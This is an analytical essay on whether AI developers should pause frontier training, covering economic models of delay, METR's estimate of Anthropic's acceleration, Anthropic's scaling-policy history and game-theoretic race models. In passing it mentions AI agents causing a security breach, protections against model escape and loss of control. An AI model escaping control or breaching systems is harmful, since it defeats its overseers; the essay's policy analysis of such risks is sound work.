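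The overhang argument therefore works as an objection to a pause that covers only training. It fails if the pause also caps chip production, and it is much weaker if the pause ends in stages, with a limit on how far each new model may go beyond the last. But capping chip production demands much more than halting training, because chips also run the models already on sale. Bostrom raises the more extreme possibility that a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models and nobody can control them.

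Even where a jump does happen, safety researchers will have had a year to prepare for it. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. He chose that figure so that a 12-month pause with frozen computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a target he took from the AI Futures Project. The figure is therefore an estimate of how productive safety research would have to be for a pause to have so large an effect, and isn't evidence that pauses work.

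### What waiting costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Some of those people would die because of a pause if it delayed stronger AI that would have saved them. A year's pause would probably cause far fewer than 62 million deaths, at least at first, because existing models would stay in use and new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials, as Bostrom notes.

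Economists have tried to work out how much risk AI's benefits justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how sensitive. Say that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. After T years society switches it off and lives on at the level it has reached. The planner wants to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by welfare afterwards:

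e^(−0.01T) × u(c), where c = e^(0.1T)

Here c is consumption relative to today's and u is welfare, which starts at 6. With the same technology, the best length of time to run the AI depends on how welfare rises with consumption. If u = 6 + ln c, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The best choice is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If u = 7 − 1/c, welfare at first rises just as steeply but never reaches 7. The best choice is then about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

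According to Bostrom, the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates. This makes sense because a person who already has plenty may care much more about living longer than about consuming more.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might prove harmful, when people learn about the harm gradually. They find that adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose. In their model, companies left to themselves adopt too quickly when others bear part of the damage. The model concerns the use of a technology, so it supports limits on release more directly than a halt to training.

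Bostrom counts years of life rather than wealth. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

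The choice is more interesting when people can wait. Each year of waiting lets safety research lower the risk of launch, but some of the people who would have benefited die. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the chance of disaster if the launch happens today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

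| Risk if launched today | Safety research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless unless the risk is very high. A short wait is enough if research is extremely productive. In the more complicated versions of Bostrom's model, which include the safety windfall and tests that reveal how risky a system is, the best choice is mostly to pause for months or a few years once the system exists. He thinks old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people.

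In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom and to an essay by Amodei, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He rejects it even though he is 58, an age at which, by Bostrom's reckoning, the argument for haste is already growing stronger. He worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

The model's main weakness is that it counts only people who are already alive, so human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work, and in his 2003 paper he argued that very long delays can be worthwhile for their sake if the delays make extinction less likely. The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of 97% of people. A plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would therefore pass his test, since that averages 42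 years per person, but hardly anyone would accept it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The reply was that people also want their parents to live, which favours haste.

Still, someone who fully accepts Bostrom's framework can favour a pause. If the risk is 20% and safety research can halve it each year, the best delay is two and a half years, a little more than Amodei hopes to gain. The answer depends much less on the value of a long life than on how dangerous the system is and how fast researchers can make it safer, and nobody has measured either of those.

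### When going slower is more dangerous

Delay can also lead to deaths by prolonging danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish two ways in which technology can cause a permanent catastrophe. *State risk* builds up while the world remains in a dangerous condition, such as one in which many people can engineer deadly germs. *Transition risk* comes from the move to a new technology, as when someone switches on a machine that nobody fully understands. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, traces the distinction to books by Bostrom, who called transition risk "step risk", and by the philosopher Toby Ord.

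If the world takes ten years to cross a dangerous stretch of technology, with a state risk of 1% a year, the total risk is about 9.5%. Crossing in five years cuts it to 4.9%, because the world spends half as long in danger. If the whole risk instead comes from a fixed series of experiments, crossing faster brings the experiments forward but leaves the total at 9.5%. And if haste makes the experiments more dangerous, so that doubling the speed quadruples the risk per year, crossing in five years raises the total to 18%. A later version of the paper, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), confirms the general rule that faster growth increases transition risk when risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.

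Stopping for good avoids all future transition risk but leaves state risk in place. A world that stays forever in a condition with even a small yearly chance of catastrophe will eventually suffer one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. They also argue that richer societies spend more on safety, so growth can make risk start falling sooner. They conclude in the abstract of their 2025 version that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

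This is a good argument against stopping technology as a whole, but it applies poorly to AI because, as the authors acknowledge, the result holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. They describe a case in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology accelerates. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely at the slower pace, but none at the faster one. People who want to slow frontier AI fear that capabilities will speed up in this way while safety research and law keep to their own timetable. Steering technology, by moving effort from capabilities to safety, avoids the problem, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

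A richer world could afford more safety measures against AI, but humans might no longer control whether to take them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if an AI system's values become fixed before anyone recognises a danger, the system may underestimate the danger and take no measures against it.

AI carries both state risk and transition risk. State risk lasts as long as a model is available, because criminals can misuse it and thieves can steal it. Transition risk comes from training its successor, whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops only the transition risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, represent this with a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate and a risk of disaster whenever the most capable model is above it. Suppose safety advances half as fast as capabilities do at full speed, and the best model is six months of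 full-speed work ahead of the threshold. If developers pause, safety needs a year to catch up, and the risk of disaster lasts all that year. If they keep going at full speed, the gap widens by half a month of work every month and safety never catches up.

Whether slowing down helps therefore depends largely on what makes safety research advance. It helps if research advances with time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but mostly prolongs the danger if research advances only when researchers have stronger models to study. Amodei needs a position between the two, that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from, and that those of 2026 are strong enough to give them a year or two of work. His essay supports this with examples of what current models can do wrong, which are reasonable evidence that there is plenty to study but weaker evidence that a year or two would be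 enough.

More advanced AI might also protect people from other dangers, so a delay could leave them exposed for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and raise the risk of extinction from natural causes by only 0.0001%. The reduction in AI risk is still larger when nuclear war and climate change are included. The 1% is a guess, but even a figure a thousand times smaller would outweigh the added natural risk.

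### Whether capabilities are outrunning safety work

The best public evidence on speed is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

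METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models are. METR settled on "around twice" and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

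METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the current acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers at the company saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

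Other evidence supports this. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report added that the company had plausibly passed that point, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of a researcher there. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no longer than necessary, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

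All these figures describe one company, and METR's covers only well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or an expert can easily check. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A doubling would still matter for any plan to slow down, because a developer that halved its pace would only return to the speed of 2024 and most of 2025.

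Nobody has a comparable figure for safety research. AI helps with that work too and may have sped it up. But much of safety research is deciding what to test and whether to believe a reassuring result, and AI's gains are best documented on tasks that need less of such judgment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have been a start. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

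## The argument that stopping alone costs much and protects little

Even if extra time would help safety research, a company that stops by itself may make things worse. The argument against a unilateral pause has five steps:

1. If one developer pauses, its rivals continue.
2. Its lead is shorter than a useful pause, so they overtake it.
3. It loses revenue, staff, influence on policy and access to the most capable models, which its safety researchers need.
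4. The companies that overtake it are less careful.
5. So the total risk goes up.

Anthropic relies on most of these steps in the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It writes that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do safety research. All five steps are open to doubt, and the second is the easiest to quantify.

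### Leads and pauses in months

In November, Amodei estimated that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and stops all progress, while its nearest rival continues at its usual speed. The rival catches up after three months, and the company that paused then falls another month behind for each month the pause continues. In general, a company with a lead of L months that pauses for P months ends up P − L months behind. The pause delays the world's best model by P or L months, whichever is smaller, because once the lead is gone the rival builds that model instead.

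However, rivals may not keep up their usual speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Other companies learn from what the leader publishes and sells, and some train their own models on the answers its models give, a practice known as distillation. They can keep copying until they catch up, but then they have to make advances themselves. The last two columns of the table show the results if the rival drops to half speed at that point.

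| Length of pause | Pauser's position afterwards | Delay to the world's best model | Position if the rival slows | Delay if the rival slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks ahead | 6 weeks | 6 weeks ahead | 6 weeks |
| 3 months | Level | 3 months | Level | 3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months behind | 3 months | 1.5 months behind | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 9 months behind | 3 months | 4.5 months behind | 7.5 months |

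Half speed is a guess, and probably a generous one for two American companies with similar staff and computing power. It may be more accurate for companies that depend heavily on distillation. One commenter in StanislavKrym's LessWrong discussion thinks Chinese developers have begun to fall behind because American ones made distillation harder.

On these figures, no company could pause alone for the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research without losing its lead. But a company three months ahead could stop for six weeks, or even ten, and still be in the lead. The second step is therefore an argument against long pauses only. It is also an argument about leaders, because a pause by the company in second place would not delay the world's best model.

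Rivals might stop too, and then the first step of the argument would fail. Companies do sometimes follow one another's example on safety. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy. But a framework is much easier to copy than a halt, and a rival could just as well use the halt to win customers and recruit staff.

A pause can also be conditional. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and signal to China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing the race. Such a pause can make sense even if rivals might not follow, as long as the chance of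 an agreement is worth more than the months lost in seeking one.

### What the pauser would lose

A company that stops training can still sell its existing models, so its revenue would shrink gradually as customers moved to better ones. The company would also find it harder to raise money for its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale on record. Investors who paid that much expected the company to keep improving its models.

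Researchers who want to build the newest systems would probably leave a developer that paused. But Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because it was known for some responsible practice. A pause might attract more people like them if they thought it would achieve something.

How much influence a company loses depends on how far behind it falls. Amodei argues that a company at the front can do more to raise the standards of the others, but he adds in a footnote that a company behind can still do so "to some extent". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race so hard, since it could set the same example from second place. He has a point if second place means a month or two behind, but a company nine months behind would have little to teach its rivals about safeguards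 for abilities that its own models did not have.

Much the same applies to research. A company that pauses keeps its models, and Amodei himself says current models still offer alignment researchers plenty to explore. In the first few months the company would lose almost nothing, and it might even gain, because people who would have been training the next model could study the present one. After a year, rivals' models might show new kinds of bad behaviour that the company could examine only as an outside customer. So the third step of the argument, like the second, becomes stronger the longer the pause lasts.

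### Whether the companies that continue are more dangerous

The fourth and fifth steps are about risk, and they depend a good deal on how one imagines a catastrophe happening. The LessWrong commenter who mentioned distillation puts the usual picture in numbers. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and only about 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad choice, because it raises the chance of disaster from about 20% to about 40%.

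Even on those figures, a lone pause could be worthwhile if it led the other companies to pause too. If a mutual pause cut the risk to 10%, say, a company that stopped would lower the overall risk as long as it had a better than two-in-three chance of persuading the rest. That is a high chance to expect from setting an example. The required chance would be lower if the difference between the companies were smaller. If the rivals' risk were 25%, it would be one in three.

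This picture assumes that only the first company to build advanced AI matters. If instead three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 27%. If one of them stops, the total falls to 19%. The pause backfires only if it raises each remaining company's risk from 10% to more than about 14.6%.

A company stopping alone could increase the danger, because the remaining companies might hurry more or the world might lose a source of protection. Amodei argues that carefully built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders want models at least as good as the attackers'. It is a weaker reason to keep going when the main fear is that a developer will lose control of its own model, since a developer that stops reduces the number of models that could get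 out of control.

The company that pauses may also not be more careful than its rivals. Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most companies do, but METR thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, and for almost a year the company ran contractors' conversations without its biological-weapons filters. This doesn't show that its rivals are safer, and OpenAI's agents caused the worst known incident of 2026. But it does mean that a company's confidence in its own care is poor evidence for the fourth step, especially when the company would lose money by concluding otherwise.

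Every company can make the same argument about the others. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, none of them will stop, although at least four of them are wrong. For now, each developer largely makes this comparison itself, but outside evaluators with access to several companies could settle who is right, or at least expose the least careful.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

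Anthropic once rejected much of this reasoning. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from September 2023, it promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. By "scaling" it meant making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. The company had to have protections against theft and escape ready before it trained a model at the next safety level, and protections against misuse ready before it released one.

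Anthropic called the promise perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. The company said it was adopting its protocols unilaterally, and it expected the rules for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic also would not count other companies' dangerous models as part of the normal background risk when it decided which safety level a model needed. If it did, each company could cite the others' models as an excuse, and they would all lower their standards. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

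The May 2025 version of the policy kept the promise in a different form. If Anthropic could not show that it had the safeguards a model required, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". It could use stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. Anthropic also added the exception for less careful rivals before 2026.

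The company never had to stop training under this promise. Its ASL-3 safeguards were ready when it applied them that month, and it later said their cost had been reasonable. The levels above ASL-3 called for protection against the most capable governments, so keeping the promise at those levels would probably have meant a long halt.

Anthropic removed it in February 2026 and gave three reasons. Its ambiguous test results made it hard to convince anyone else to act. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in the US federal government. The requirements at higher levels were also very hard for one company to meet. Anthropic had considered defining those levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

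The company deserves some credit for that last decision. A company that does not intend to keep a promise should say so, and quietly making the promise meaningless would have been worse. But a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind matters only when they do. In 2023 the company had already written that higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and it offered to pause if those breakthroughs did not come, but it withdrew the offer as that outcome became likely.

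Anthropic's best defence is that it had never planned to pause alone for long. It had hoped that by the time models became so capable, the world would see the danger and governments would help to coordinate the response. A lone pause would then have lasted only until a common rule replaced it. By 2026 no common rule was in sight, which is a reason to think a pause would achieve less than the company had hoped. Whether a pause would make the world less safe is a separate question, and the February policy says only that it "could", adding that the situation "has not yet arisen".

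### What the current policy promises

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Instead, Appendix A lists three scenarios in which the company's duties depend on its competitors.

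| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay development and release until it can |
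| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

"Highly capable" refers roughly to the threshold for automated research, so the two promises to delay don't cover a model that helps people make biological weapons but falls below that threshold. The promises may still matter soon, because Anthropic said in November that it had met the part of the threshold that concerns AI-accelerated progress.

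The first scenario fits the reasoning about leads, since a company that is clearly ahead can use its lead to be careful and speed up when a rival catches up. But the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor would "soon" build a similar model. The promise therefore covers a situation that Amodei describes as unusual.

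The second scenario is also hard to satisfy, since a single careless competitor rules it out. The table omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

In April 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to say that it "would strongly consider" pausing development or release to make its models safer, even in cases that the appendix does not cover. The company described this as mostly a clarification. The new wording allows a pause but does not require one, so outsiders could not say that Anthropic had broken its word if it considered a pause and decided against it.

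OpenAI's framework applies its requirements from the start, whereas under Anthropic's appendix the duty to delay begins only when there is good evidence about competitors. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements in response to a rival's release, but says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

If one rival is reckless, both OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's can allow the company to proceed. OpenAI must announce that it is making an exception, which gives critics something to object to, while Anthropic only has to conclude that the conditions for a delay are not met. However, OpenAI's clause can only lower its standards, whereas two of Anthropic's scenarios could push it to raise its own to match a more careful competitor. Either policy would work better if companies could see one another's safeguards clearly, which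 they mostly cannot do at present.

### What companies have held back

The clearest case of a voluntary delay is Anthropic's. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

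Nolan reports that Anthropic had also, in recent months, moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a trial in which the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

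Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It would use up half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project disagrees about how much the delay would slow the technology. Lifland reports that in the group's model, it sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the training run can start with better methods.

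| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Both assessments could be right. A company loses sales when a product reaches customers six weeks late, even if the research behind it has hardly slowed. In that case, the delay is better evidence of what a late release costs than of what a company would lose by actually halting progress. It also adds little safety beyond the better security, because the research has hardly slowed. Someone who wanted to know what a company loses by pausing alone would need to see one stop its capabilities research as well.

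Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is less polite, comparing the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. On LessWrong, a commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a trick. Neither had any evidence, and Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to check.

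Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay, and Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning. This is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Investors may have been reacting to those rumours, or may have thought the delay would help avoid an expensive accident. They would probably react very differently to a year's delay.

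In the other main case, which was involuntary, a US export-control order kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Anthropic remained a leading developer afterwards, which might suggest that a company can survive a stop.

The nineteen-day withdrawal is weak evidence about a pause in training. A withdrawal cuts off income at once but leaves the company free to train its next model, whereas a pause in training lets income continue for a while but gives up future progress. Most of the loss from a pause therefore comes months later, when rivals have something better to sell. Nineteen days is also too short for many customers to rebuild their systems around another company's models. And because the government had imposed the stop, Anthropic's staff had no reason to conclude that their employer had given up the race, and rivals had no example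 of restraint to follow.

OpenAI's halt to training after the breach by its agents is closer to a real test, since the company stopped the relevant activity without waiting for others. But it was responding to an emergency, and a company with a security hole to close would have had reason to stop even if it had no concern about the wider race.

These cases at least rule out the strongest form of the argument, that competition prevents a developer from stopping even briefly. Two of the leading companies have held back training for their own reasons within about half a year. But neither has tried the long, complete and voluntary stop that supporters of a unilateral pause usually mean.

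### The charge of self-interest

The argument against stopping alone is convenient for companies that profit from continuing. Karpf (2026) raised this problem in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares. He wrote that the company was winning the race. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubted that the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

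A leading company can also benefit from a joint slowdown, because it keeps its lead if everyone slows equally. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". So Anthropic has commercial reasons both to oppose pausing alone and to support coordinated pacing. A company in fourth place would find coordinated pacing less attractive, because it would remain behind.

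The criticism sharpened on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the removal of the promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

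On 19 November, as the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, Nolan reports. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the rest of the industry towards self-improving AI. That complaint challenges the first step of the argument, because if Anthropic's speed is part of the reason its rivals hurry, it cannot treat their hurry as something it has no influence over.

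Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and that it has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts about half of this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances compel its choice in ways that are not obvious from outside. The November delay fits Amodei's description, but the company has given no figure for what it gave up.

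Another, simpler reply is that a convenient argument can still be sound. A company that wants everyone to slow down but refuses to do so alone is being consistent, just as people who favour higher taxes do not usually send the government extra money. The comparison is imperfect because paying only the tax you owe does not put anyone else in danger, and Anthropic says that its work might.

Motive matters most where outsiders have to trust the company's judgment, as they do at the fourth step. Nobody can calculate from public information whether Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, or by how much. Anthropic's conduct when it has a clear lead would be better evidence. It could then wait without immediately falling behind, and the first scenario in its own policy would require it to wait until it could make a strong case for safety. If it found a reason to go ahead without one, the competition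 argument would no longer explain its decision.

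## When is racing rational? The mathematical models

Whether a company loses by stopping depends on what its rivals do, and their choices may depend on what they expect the company to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. A game consists of players, the choices open to them, and *payoffs*, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A choice is *dominant* if it is best for a player whatever the others do.

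An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, so companies that all fear a catastrophe could still rationally keep building. But the same race can have a second equilibrium in which they all hold back. Much of the difference between the models is in when that second equilibrium exists.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

The simplest model appears in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In it, exactly one of two countries will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less spending on reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a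 chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. If both keep to the baseline, each expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c and leaves its rival with 4 − c. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − c. When c is 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row country's first:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
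|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Accelerating is the dominant strategy because it earns a country 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, though each would get 6 if both held back. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each country would gain by breaking it.

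If c rises to 3 and nothing else changes, the game becomes a different one:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now a country that accelerates alone gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if both held back, so holding back together is an equilibrium. Accelerating together is also an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets only 1. This is a *trust game*, often called a stag hunt after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In general, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 here.

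Accelerating is the best reply to an accelerating rival in both tables, so the case against a unilateral pause holds as long as the rival would carry on. The case against a mutual pause depends on the game being a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying. In the trust game, each side would rather comply, but only if it is sure enough that the other will too.

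The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a threshold for how dangerous AI must be for the trust game to apply. In its model, not building is worth 0, winning is worth W, and doom, which occurs with probability q if anyone builds, is worth −D. A player whose rival has paused gains by building only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so the game becomes a trust game once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

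One commenter on the post pointed out that, for an individual leader, fast AI could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. That would make W much larger and raise the switching point. This is a reasonable worry about company heads, several of whom have talked about AI ending disease.

The payoff for losing does not appear in the formula, although fear of losing is the usual reason for racing. It does affect how much a player must trust its rival before pausing. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, and the payoffs are 1 for winning and −9 for doom. If the payoff for losing to the rival is −1, a player should pause when it is more than 44% sure that the rival will pause. If the payoff for losing is −5, it must be more than 71% sure. A strong fear of losing cannot turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, but where trust is scarce, both players may race anyway.

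The same point weakens an argument by Katzke and Futerman (2024). They start from two assumptions that people often use to justify an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of loss of control, so the situation is a trust dilemma and cooperation is the sounder strategy. They are probably right that it is a trust dilemma, but a decisive military advantage also makes it very dangerous to trust a rival who then cheats.

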